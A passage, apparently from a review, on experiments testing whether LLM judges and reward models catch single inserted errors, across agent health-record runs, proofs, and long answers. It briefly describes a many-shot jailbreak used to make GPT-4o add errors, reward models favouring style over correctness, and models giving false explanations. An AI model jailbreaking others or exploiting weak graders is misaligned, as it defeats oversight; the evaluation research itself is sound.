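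The test suits RAGAS, however, because the pipeline creates its levels by altering more and more separate facts, and RAGAS counts how many facts match. Its average score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts that the pipeline leaves unchanged. A judge that gave more weight to the fact the question asked about would get a worse correlation, even if this weighting made its scores more useful.

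Some of the judges' shortfall may also come from their coarse scoring scale rather than from missed errors. Their rubric reserved a 4 for answers that were "factually correct" apart from very minor omissions or imprecisions. Under a strict reading, A1 to A4 all deserved a 3 or lower, so at least two of them had to share a score. A judge that followed the rubric and never put two versions in the wrong order could easily get a tau between −0.84 and −0.95.

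All the judges were open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers did not thoroughly test judges that reason before answering. The results are better evidence for splitting an answer into claims than for any limit on what current judges can do.

### Testing for a downward trend

In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) propose testing a language model before trusting it with a task, by adding more and more noise to its input and checking whether its performance falls. Their "judge", GPT-5 mini, labelled data instead of grading answers. For example, it decided whether a film review was positive or identified an iris species from flower measurements. The researchers knew the right labels, so they could measure its accuracy directly.

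They repeated each task five times at every noise level and fitted a straight line:

performance = β₀ + β₁ × noise + random error

They then used a one-sided test to check whether the slope, β₁, was below zero. If it was significantly negative, they called the model sensitive to noise on that task.

For text, the researchers added noise such as typos and dropped words. Accuracy fell significantly on all four datasets, with slopes ranging from −0.21 for IMDB film reviews to −0.42 for SST-2, another sentiment dataset. For tables of numbers, they added random amounts to the values. Performance fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks that involved predicting a number.

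Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a flat trend as a warning that the model may be relying on memorised data or other shortcuts instead of the values in front of it. But a flat trend has other possible causes:

- the model was already close to guessing, so noise couldn't make it much worse;
- the useful information was in the columns that contained no numbers, which the researchers left unchanged;
- the decline was real but too small to detect with five repetitions.

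The researchers compared the two groups on clean data to see whether insensitivity predicted poor performance. Median accuracy was 62% on the insensitive datasets and 69% on the sensitive ones, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4 to +19 percentage points, so there may be no real difference.

A significant slope can be misleading too. A classification task counted as sensitive if performance fell under either of two kinds of noise, which made a false positive more likely than with a single test. A straight line also shows only the overall trend, so a task could pass the test even if performance rose between two noise levels.

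A downward slope here means something different from the falling scores in the EURECOM study, where GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell because typos and missing words destroyed information it needed. A judge's scores for corrupted answers should fall because it has detected the errors. They could also fall because the noise confused it, so a judge could pass the noise test and still miss a wrong date in clean, fluent prose.

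### One altered sentence in different places

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, kept the number of errors at one and varied the text around it. They took passages from Wikipedia and changed a single sentence by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article. Zero to nine sentences came before the altered one, and zero to nine came after it. These were either the original neighbouring sentences or a passage from an unrelated article.

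Seven language models compared each altered passage with the original and scored how similar the two were in meaning, from 0 to 100. The models did not have to decide which version was true, and a high score isn't necessarily a mistake, since the passages were nearly identical. The experiment measures how much weight a judge gives to a difference when it can see both texts.

Of the types of change tested, every model penalised negation the most and swapping "and" with "or" the least. With the original context, the average scores for these two changes differed by 37 points for GPT-4o but only 5 or 6 for the three GPT-5.6 models. This ordering is partly reasonable, because swapping "and" with "or" sometimes barely changes the meaning. The design can't show whether the models understood the negated sentences or simply reacted to the word "not".

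Models that agree with each other may also disagree with people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people scored colour errors about 20 points lower than age errors, while GPT-4o's scores for the two did not differ significantly.

Similarity scores rose with passage length for every model. If the score depended only on the share of unchanged sentences, a passage of k sentences with one altered would score 100 × (k − 1)/k, which is 90 for ten sentences and about 95 for nineteen. GPT-4o scored below this value at almost every length, and GPT-5.6 Sol always scored above it. When one sentence was negated in passages of 15 to 19 sentences, Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or higher, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. A developer who treated any score below 90 as a sign of an error would catch most of these changes with the older GPT-4o but almost none with the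 newer Sol.

**Position.** GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalised changes in the first half of a passage more than changes in the second half, on average by up to 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma 4. For the other five models, the difference was at most about one point when the context was original. Much of Gemma 4's gap came from the prompt. When the researchers removed the prompt's descriptions of four score bands, the effect on negated sentences dropped from 6.0 points to 0.9. An experimenter who always puts the error in the opening sentence could therefore overestimate how well some judges do on errors elsewhere.

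**Context.** Surrounding the altered sentence with unrelated text raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of model and type of change, by as much as 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences can contradict the altered one and make the change seem worse. This would fit the Independence Day example, where a new date clashes with the rest of the answer. But a changed fact about an airport also matters less to the meaning of a passage that is mostly about a film, which could also explain the higher scores. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

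The researchers also gave Gemma pairs of identical passages, which should always score 100. With three of the four prompts, more than 99% did. The other prompt had Gemma break each passage into short statements consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and a program then counted exact matches. Identical passages averaged only 58, because Gemma often worded the same statement differently the second time. When the researchers compared altered pairs with identical pairs of equal length, the altered pair scored higher in 37 to 41% of cases, where about 50% would mean the alterations had no effect. Splitting a text into claims worked well in the EURECOM study, where a model compared the meaning of the claims, but it fails when a program requires identical wording.

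### An unrelated word in a model's own reply

The negated sentences and swapped names mostly still read naturally, but *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) used an obviously implausible edit. While a model was answering a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe". The model then had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models, with 100 questions and 101 replacements for each.

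Three of the 19 models then read all the replies, including their own, and labelled the reactions by majority vote. A reply could have more than one label:

| Reaction | Share of replies, by model |
|---|---|
| Became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarked that a word was wrong or out of place | 1–46% |
| Stated that one word had replaced another | 0–1.3% |

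When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote, "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." It corrected itself but didn't mention any interference. Larger models were not consistently more likely to remark on the odd word. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters did so in 46% of its replies, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion did so in 14%.

These percentages cannot be compared with a judge's detection rate. Nobody had asked the models to look for errors, and they were still writing an answer while the program kept changing it. A model could also repair its reply without comment, which a count of explicit remarks would miss.

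Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word it produced. For all 19 models, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 higher just after a replacement than in the model's normal answer. The rise was largest for gpt-oss-20B, which gave its next words about 58% of the usual probability (e^−0.54). It remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies.

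Cetoli interprets this as a gap between what a model registers internally and what it writes. The surprisal figures are weak evidence of noticing, though, because almost any text is harder to predict after a random word. The study also compares the surprisal of the words after each replacement with the average for a whole normal answer, rather than with the surprisal at the same point in that answer. Replacing "the" with a word that fits the sentence would show how much of the rise occurs because the new word is odd and how much comes from any change to the text.

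When the models did comment, they often gave a false explanation. One Qwen model blamed a typo in the user's question, and another apologised for writing "Rowboat" and claimed it had meant to say "That's all!"

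## Reward models tested on pairs that differ by one error

A reward model writes no feedback, so the only sign that it detected an inserted error is a lower score for the corrupted copy. Son and colleagues compared these scores on just 54 Korean pairs, and their two reward models scored the original higher less than half the time. Later researchers used hundreds or thousands of pairs, and some also checked whether the reward models that do best on pairs are the best for training language models.

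### From two scores to a preference

The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores of two answers into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Here r1 and r2 are the scores, and P is the probability that the first answer is the better one. Training adjusts the reward model to make P as high as possible for the answers that people preferred. Only the difference between the scores matters:

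| Score gap (r1 − r2) | Probability that the first answer is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but the score fell only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

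A test of pair accuracy would count the first comparison as a success, although the formula gives the correct answer only a 50.2% chance of being better. A language model trained on these scores would gain 0.01 by correcting the word and 0.19 by adding the clause.

How much a small gap in scores affects training also depends on the algorithm. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses a common one called GRPO, which generates several answers to a question, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 4.48, 4.48, 4.47 and 4.47, the results are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the training signal comes entirely from a gap of 0.01. If the scores are 5.5, 4.48, 4.47 and 3.5, the two middle answers end up only about 0.014 apart, instead of 2. An error that barely lowers the score therefore has little influence on training unless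 the answers would otherwise score almost the same.

Harmless edits show how large a score difference must be to suggest that a reward model noticed an error. *DynaCF* (2026) changes the formatting, length or tone of the preferred answer, keeps its content, and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. Since the rejected answer stays the same, this change equals the difference in score between the two versions of the preferred answer. If such edits typically move the score by 0.5, a drop of 0.1 after inserting a wrong date is weak evidence that the reward model noticed the error.

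### RM-Bench and the influence of style

RM-Bench presents correct and incorrect answers in more and less attractive styles. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, mathematics, code and safety, but only the chat pairs contain inserted errors. GPT-4o wrote the correct chat answers. The researchers then got it to add factual errors through many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a prompt full of examples in which a model complies with requests it would normally refuse. Annotators checked that the originals were right and the altered answers wrong. Out of 519 suitable prompts, 183 pairs remained according to the paper's text, or 129 according to its table of statistics.

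GPT-4o generated several solutions to each mathematics and code problem, and the researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. Each safety pair has one answer that refuses a request and one that complies.

Each answer comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer in markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. They are "easy" when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. These are results for some of the nearly 40 models tested in 2024:

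| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX-RM-8B | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best overall average but did worse than guessing on the hard pairs as a whole. It scored 28.4% on the hard mathematics pairs and 30.7% on the hard code pairs. Its published averages imply that it scored between 27% and 40% on the hard chat pairs, which contain the inserted errors, and at least 87% on the hard safety pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models respond more to style than to substance. This is a fair reading of the drop from easy to hard pairs, for both the inserted errors and GPT-4o's own failed solutions.

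The hard chat pairs also differ greatly in content. The short answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed incorrect ones average 406 in plain text and 489 in markdown. Some readers might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a correct one-sentence summary. Even the normal pairs aren't quite balanced, because the detailed incorrect chat answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones.

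A high score on hard pairs isn't enough to show that a model notices errors. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it favoured plain, short answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found a similar trade-off in existing methods for correcting style bias, which raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones. A reward model that judges only the content should do well at all three difficulty levels.

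Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a successor to the 2024 leader on 26 million preference pairs checked by people and language models. They also added pairs that those checks had discarded, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.6% on easy pairs, 96.9% on normal pairs and 93.5% on hard ones. Without the swapped pairs, it scored 86.5% on hard pairs. The data doesn't account for all of the improvement, because a Qwen model of the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs, reached only 70.1% on hard pairs.

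### One wrong insertion in a long answer

Most RM-Bench answers are a few hundred tokens long. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can find one error in a much longer text. It called this a needle-in-a-haystack test, after earlier tests in which a model has to find one fact in a long document.

The researchers chose 100 instructions and left out reasoning problems, where an error would disrupt the steps that follow. Gemini 2.5 answered each instruction at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted false information or harmful content into one copy of each answer. They put a similar statement that was true or harmless at the same place in the other copy, as a control.

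Longer answers had more insertion points, from one in the shortest to eight in the longest. That makes 36 insertion points per instruction, or 3,600 for 100 instructions. Two kinds of insertion bring the total to 7,200, which matches the published number of pairs if each pair tests one insertion.

The researchers tested two evaluators. One was the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and the other was GPT-4o, in its version from August 2024.

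| | Effect of a longer answer | Effect of the error's position |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Accuracy was fairly stable | Accuracy was higher for errors near the end |
| GPT-4o | Accuracy was fairly high at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, then generally fell | Accuracy was higher at the beginning and end than in the middle |

Huang and colleagues plot accuracy on factual errors and harmful content in separate heat maps, but their written analysis describes one set of trends for both and gives no percentages. GPT-4o wrote each false statement to fit the surrounding text, so recognising it takes knowledge or careful reading. The harmful phrases came from a fixed list based on common safety problems, and a reward model could recognise many of them from the wording alone. On RM-Bench, the original Skywork model averaged 95.7% on safety and 69.5% on chat. The pattern for harmful phrases is therefore a poor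 guide to how length and position affect the detection of factual errors.

The longest answers also provide only about 100 pairs for each position and kind of insertion. An accuracy near 50% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring positions could easily be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that Skywork's training data explains its results. Each training pair begins with the same instruction and differs only later, which may teach the model to concentrate on the end. The design of reward models could have the same effect, since many calculate the score from their internal state at the last token. Moving the same error to different positions in shorter answers, and retraining the model on pairs that differ near the start, would help separate these explanations.

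GPT-4o's decline may partly depend on whether it compared the answers directly or scored them separately. In the main benchmark, which uses ordinary answers from different models, it picked the best answer 61% of the time when it saw them together but only 41% when it scored them separately. The drop occurred because it often gave two answers the same score, and the researchers counted ties as failures. If it also scored the copies separately in the needle test, ties would become more likely as the answers got longer, because one false sentence would matter less in a longer answer.

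Results on the main benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, are also a reason for caution about the progress on RM-Bench. From Skywork's v0.2 model to the 2025 model trained on the 26 million pairs, average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 92.8% on RM-Bench but only from 68.2% to 71.5% on Long-form RewardBench.

### Proofs that a program can check

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical proofs written in Lean 4, a language in which a program checks every step. This avoids disputes over whether an answer is false, which can arise with statements about history or poetry. Each of the 250 pairs contains a proof that Lean accepts and an incorrect alternative. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the incorrect versions using five strategies, with 50 pairs for each. For four of the strategies, the researchers filtered out trivial errors and kept only text that Lean could read but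 rejected as a proof. The fifth produces Python code, which Lean can't read.

The evaluators were language models, including some trained as judges, rather than ordinary reward models. In the pairwise test, a model got credit only if it chose the correct proof in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| How Claude produced the incorrect version | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B (judge) | Gödel-V2-32B (prover) |
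|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed one point in a correct proof | 46% | 26% | 44% | 8% |
| Added comments defending a flawed proof | 52% | 40% | 44% | 28% |
| Wrote Python code instead of a proof | 72% | 38% | 96% | 46% |
| Wrote a proof with a typical model mistake | 50% | 46% | 18% | 18% |
| Wrote a long, impressive but wrong proof | 60% | 36% | 20% | 22% |

Only the first strategy produces a corrupted copy in the sense used here. In the others, different authors usually wrote the two texts, so a judge could react to differences in style, length or comments. Claude scored 46% on the 50 pairs with single-point changes (95% interval: 33% to 60%), and GPT-5.2 performed at the level of guessing.

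Models that specialise in writing Lean proofs did poorly. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that these models learn from correct proofs and get little training in finding mistakes. Position bias also contributed. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was mostly choosing the first proof.

Some of the published results are inconsistent. The researchers conclude that most models perform at or below chance, but 17 of the 26 models in the pairwise ranking scored above the 25% expected by chance, several of them only barely. The text reports that most commercial and judge models scored 94 to 100% on the Python pairs, but the table lists the three commercial models at between 38% and 72%. Claude's overall score is 59.8%, but its five category scores average 56%. The first figure fits 140 correct choices out of 234 pairs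 and the second fits 140 out of 250, so 16 pairs may have had no usable result and been counted as failures only in the category scores.

Ulusan and colleagues want a reward model to rank failed proofs, which the benchmark doesn't directly test. Lean already separates correct proofs from incorrect ones, but it gives an almost complete proof the same zero as a hopeless one. A direct test would require pairs in which both proofs are wrong but one is closer to success.

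### Pair accuracy and training results

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested whether reward models with higher pair accuracy produce better language models, using four reward models and the language models trained on them. The correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55, which is encouraging but not significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, an older set of ordinary preference pairs, the correlation was 0.21.

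Larger comparisons since then have been less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used 13 reward models to train each of four language models. They measured improvement with another reward model, whose scores stood in for the true quality of answers. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy on pairs and the improvement from training with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

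Their mathematical analysis helps to explain why. In a simplified case where changing the probability of one answer doesn't directly affect similar answers, the push that training gives an answer is

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a reward model fails to penalise the wrong date, 1896, for the Suez Canal. This hardly matters if the language model almost never writes 1896. It also does little harm if the corrupted answer still scores below the model's average, since training will make that answer less likely anyway. The failure is dangerous when the language model often makes the error in answers with above-average scores, but pair accuracy counts all three cases as equally bad.

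An incorrect score can help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a model with one excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and several bad ones worth −1. When the mediocre answer was initially more likely than the excellent one, a model trained on the true values settled on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the mediocre answer was scored −1 instead, the model moved directly to the excellent one. The researchers also designed a version of pair accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary pair accuracy, but the correlations were still weak.

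Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. On three sets of ordinary preference pairs, their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers then trained the same language model separately with each. The rewards rose in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

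Gemini 3 Pro compared the two reward models' explanations with reference explanations. RRM-32B's reason didn't match the reference in 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the test set. For Qwen3-14B, the range was 20% to 40%. Rewarding the right answer for its bullet points, for example, could teach a language model to add bullet points. This explanation is plausible, but two reward models can differ in many other ways. Gemini also wrote the reference explanations, so a valid reason missing from them might count as a mismatch.

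*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better language model, although larger reward models generally did better. The smallest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, tended to make the language model's answers longer. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the new benchmark's ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after training. The published correlations are consistent with a comparison of only six models, which would be too few to rule out luck.

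None of these comparisons isolates accuracy on pairs that differ by one inserted error. Huang and colleagues report no such training experiment for the needle test, and Ulusan and colleagues call the link an open question for their benchmark.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* is the closest match for this section because it tests a reward on minimally corrupted answers and also trains a model with it. The reward is the probability that DeepSeek V4 Flash assigns to having written an answer itself. The experimenters used fixed rules to corrupt 100 correct answers in each of four subjects, for example by changing the final number or turning "==" into "!=" in a program. The correct version received the higher reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the subject. Training a small Qwen model on this reward raised its accuracy by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points.

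This shows that a reward with high pair accuracy can work, but it doesn't show that the pair accuracy caused the improvement. In two of the subjects, the edit changed only the final answer and left the reasoning intact, so DeepSeek could have reacted to the contradiction between them. A reward can also fail for unrelated reasons. When GPT-5 Mini replaced DeepSeek, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 55.7% to 33.1% because the small model started writing numbers in a format that the grading program didn't accept.

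### Training on corrupted pairs

If reward models give nearly equal scores to answers that differ by a small error, one remedy is to train them on such pairs. This could be efficient because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, each training pair pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability that the correct answer is preferred. A score gap of 0.01 gives a push of 0.498, close to the 0.5 from a tied pair, while a gap of 3 gives only 0.047. Errors that barely change the score are therefore among the most useful examples for training the reward model, even though its scores on them are of little use for training a language model.

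A reward model may learn to recognise incidental signs of editing instead of the error. If the corrupted copies are always slightly more formal, for example, the model can get the training pairs right by penalising formality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method called Crome that addresses this with two kinds of pairs. Some contain an answer and a copy that is better or worse in one important respect, such as accuracy. Others differ only in irrelevant ways and are labelled "tie" to teach the reward model to give both answers the same score. These tied pairs serve the same purpose in training as harmless edits do in testing.

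*StructReward* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model that solves the problems. A stronger language model rewrites exactly one step of a correct solution, and the solver is trained to recognise errors using the original and altered versions. A program checks that only one step has changed and that the solution is still readable, but not that the new step is wrong.

Rewarding a generative reward model only for correct choices may also teach it bad reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way on ordinary preference pairs, its accuracy on one test set rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with a mismatched reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if both the choice and the reason were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of mismatched reasons fell to 29.2%. Inserted errors would suit this training well, because the experimenter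 already knows the right reason and doesn't need another model to supply it.

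## Experiments that change what the evaluator is given

An evaluator may miss an inserted error because it lacks the information needed to catch it or because it doesn't use information it has. Experimenters can separate these causes by keeping the error the same and changing what the evaluator receives.

In the FBI checklist, the main judge caught more factual errors when it had the original answer as a reference. This suggests that evidence may help evaluators, but the definition of a miss changed at the same time.

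### Errors in an agent's work with health records

In the November 2026 clinical study, Ghafouri showed judges the same errors with four different amounts of evidence. The study used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks written by doctors. In some tasks, an agent (a language model that can use software tools) must look up a patient's potassium level and order a replacement dose if the level is too low. The agent sends requests and orders to the record system, reads the responses and gives a final answer.

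Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs. Two open-weight agents produced 137 of them, and each of these had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter checker that follows fixed rules. The other 56 were scripts based on the benchmark's reference solutions, including 32 of the 34 runs with medication orders. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The last column below shows how often six judges, on average, flagged each error when they could see the entire run:

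| Error | Faulty copies | Final answer unchanged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 50% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 99% |
| Order, or lack of one, that conflicts with a lab result | 60 | 100% | 78% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value that contradicts the health record | 60 | 0% | 49% |
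| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 72% | 80% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 95% |

The judges were open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They also saw 60 runs with harmless edits, such as fields in a different order or an extra zero after a decimal. These are the average results when the judges had to check each step:

| What the judge saw besides the task | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | False alarms |
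|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Final answer and tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Results were similar when the judges were given a more general instruction to decide whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and still couldn't tell them from faulty ones. When they saw everything, their paired discrimination was 0.80 for errors that left the answer unchanged, with 8% false alarms. Changing the instruction for the same evidence changed paired discrimination by at most 0.10, so most of the misses in the first row came from missing information.

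### Why some errors are impossible to detect

Suppose an agent should check a patient's potassium level before ordering a dose. The faulty copy leaves out the check but keeps the order and the final answer. A judge that sees only the task and the final answer receives exactly the same text for both runs. If it flags that text 56% of the time, it will flag both runs at that rate:

expected paired discrimination = 0.56 − 0.56 = 0

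About 74% of the faulty copies left the final answer unchanged, so a judge that saw only the answer couldn't detect them. A larger model or a better prompt can't help, because the two inputs are identical. The judge may give different verdicts on a particular pair by chance, but it will favour each run equally often. Mohammadi notes that this argument doesn't cover judges that can look things up themselves. A judge with access to the request log could find out that an agent had skipped a check.

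The judges did no better when the error changed the answer. In those cases they could see the false statement but often had nothing to compare it with. If an agent reports a magnesium level of 1.9 when the record has 1.4, both numbers look plausible. Seeing the agent's tool calls doesn't help much, since a request for a lab result doesn't contain the result. Once the judges could read the record system's responses, paired discrimination for misreported values rose from about zero to 0.63.

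The benchmark's own grader has a similar limitation. It checks final answers and the orders an agent sends, but not whether the agent looked up the lab result first, so it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped this step. The rule-based checker caught all 38 but missed all 60 wrong codes, which a majority of the judges caught. Together, the checker and the majority vote caught 97% of all the errors.

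An evaluator can miss errors even when it has the evidence needed to detect them. Mohammadi varied the evidence and the instructions separately in the customer-support test. When the 14-billion-parameter judge saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on errors that left the reply unchanged was 0.69. Asking it to check each step raised this to 1.00.

The difference came mainly from minor errors of procedure. In 50 runs, the agent fetched the customer's order a second time instead of reading the returns policy. The judge caught 6 of these errors when told to assess the reply and all 50 when told to check each step. It had the same evidence both times, so the change in instruction accounts for the other 44.

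The judge missed a different kind of error even when it had every step and the stricter instruction. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. In the original test, the step-checking judge missed 41 of these. In 11 of the 41, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

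### The agent's reasoning and misreported values

Showing the agent's reasoning lowered paired discrimination for misreported values from 0.63 to 0.45. This accounts for nearly all of the drop from 0.68 to 0.59 in the last row of the table.

Ghafouri did not test why this happened. One possible reason is that the false value could appear in both the agent's reasoning and its answer, so the judge would read two statements that agree and only one, the record system's response, that contradicts them. The judge may also be more lenient when the reasoning sounds competent. An experimenter could test the first explanation by putting the false value only in the answer and leaving the true value in the reasoning. If repetition is the problem, the reasoning should then help the judge catch the error.

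Misreported values were also the most serious errors that judges still missed with full evidence. Of the errors that most judges missed, 18 could have caused harm that needed treatment, or worse, under Ghafouri's rules. All 18 were misreported values. MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma 3, also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that medical training didn't guarantee a safer judge.

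The average false-alarm rate is low, but the rate varies between tasks. The judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped lab check, but their paired discrimination for that error was no higher than 0.74, so they must have flagged at least 21% of the matching correct runs. False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the runs flagged by the best judge would be faulty.

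The harmless edits caused little change, but they were very mild. Replacing a drug's code with another valid code for the same drug would be a harder test of whether the judges react to clinical errors or to any unfamiliar code.

### Judges that have the true sources

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, gave judges all the evidence they needed but misled the model that wrote the answer. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question from supplied passages. A model picked one fact that the answer depended on and rewrote every passage that contained it. For example, it changed the rise in attendance during Caitlin Clark's first season in the US women's basketball league from 48% to 35%.

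GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages. The same three models then judged each answer against the true passages, without knowing what had changed. The main results cover the 275 questions for which the alteration passed five checks, including a check that no trace of the original fact remained.

This method avoids some of the problems with editing a finished answer. The writer builds its text around the false fact from the start, so no awkward transition or change of tone reveals the error. But the experimenter can't be sure the error will appear. Each model adopted the false fact in only about half of its answers, and in many of the others it refused to answer or avoided the fact.

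| What the answer did | Verdicts that flagged an error |
|---|---|
| Gave the false value | 85% of 1,212 |
| Gave both values | 67% of 132 |
| Gave the true value | 0% of 42 |

The judges had a passage that contradicted the false value, so a lack of information can't explain the 15% they missed. They either overlooked the contradiction or treated it as too small to report. Some answers may also have been mislabelled, since a language model identified which ones had adopted the false value.

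Answers that gave both values were harder for the judge, perhaps because it could find the true value in the text and stop looking. Something similar may have happened with the agent's reasoning, where a statement that agreed with the answer seemed to distract from the record.

Selvam and Ghosh wanted to learn whether judges are lenient towards their own model's answers. They had all three judges grade every answer, then compared each model's verdict on its own answer with the other two judges' verdicts. Any leniency was small. A model was 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch the false value in its own answer than the other two were, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less likely to 1.7 points more likely.

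The experiment also shows how a study can mistake correct flags for false alarms. The judges flagged about a third of the refusals, although these didn't contain the false value. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms of various kinds and found no clear mistakes by the judges. In some, the judge had found a different error, while in others the label was wrong or the case was unclear. For instance, an answer that describes the sources as inconsistent is wrong if the true passages agree.

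An evaluator with too little evidence can flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that an answer relies on an out-of-date internet standard. With both the old and the new document, GPT-5.5 identified the fault in 46 of 48 answers, Gemini in 43 and Claude in 37. In a pilot, Gemini had only the citation. It objected to all 24 faulty answers, a detection rate of 100% if any objection counts, but gave the right reason for only 11.

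### When no criterion covers the error

A judge can also have the evidence and the knowledge to catch an error but never receive a question about it. This can happen with a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular question. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, doctors wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. A language model decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

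score = points earned / total positive points available

Take a question from an adult with a mild headache, and this invented rubric:

- recommends a common painkiller (5 points);
- advises seeing a doctor if the headache becomes severe or lasts several days (5 points);
- asks about other medicines (3 points);
- recommends antibiotics (−6 points).

An answer that suggests 500 mg of paracetamol and meets the other two positive criteria earns 13 out of 13. If an experimenter changes the dose to 50,000 mg, following the answer could be fatal, but it still recommends a common painkiller, advises when to see a doctor and asks about other medicines. A judge that answers every question correctly gives it 13 out of 13 again, because none of the questions concerns the dose.

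In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrated the problem with a similar hundredfold overdose, then measured how common the problem is. OpenAI's o3 wrote answers to questions from three medical benchmarks. A second model inserted one of 13 kinds of error without seeing the rubric. A program limited the size of each edit, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's diagnosis or care.

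| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Corrupted copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
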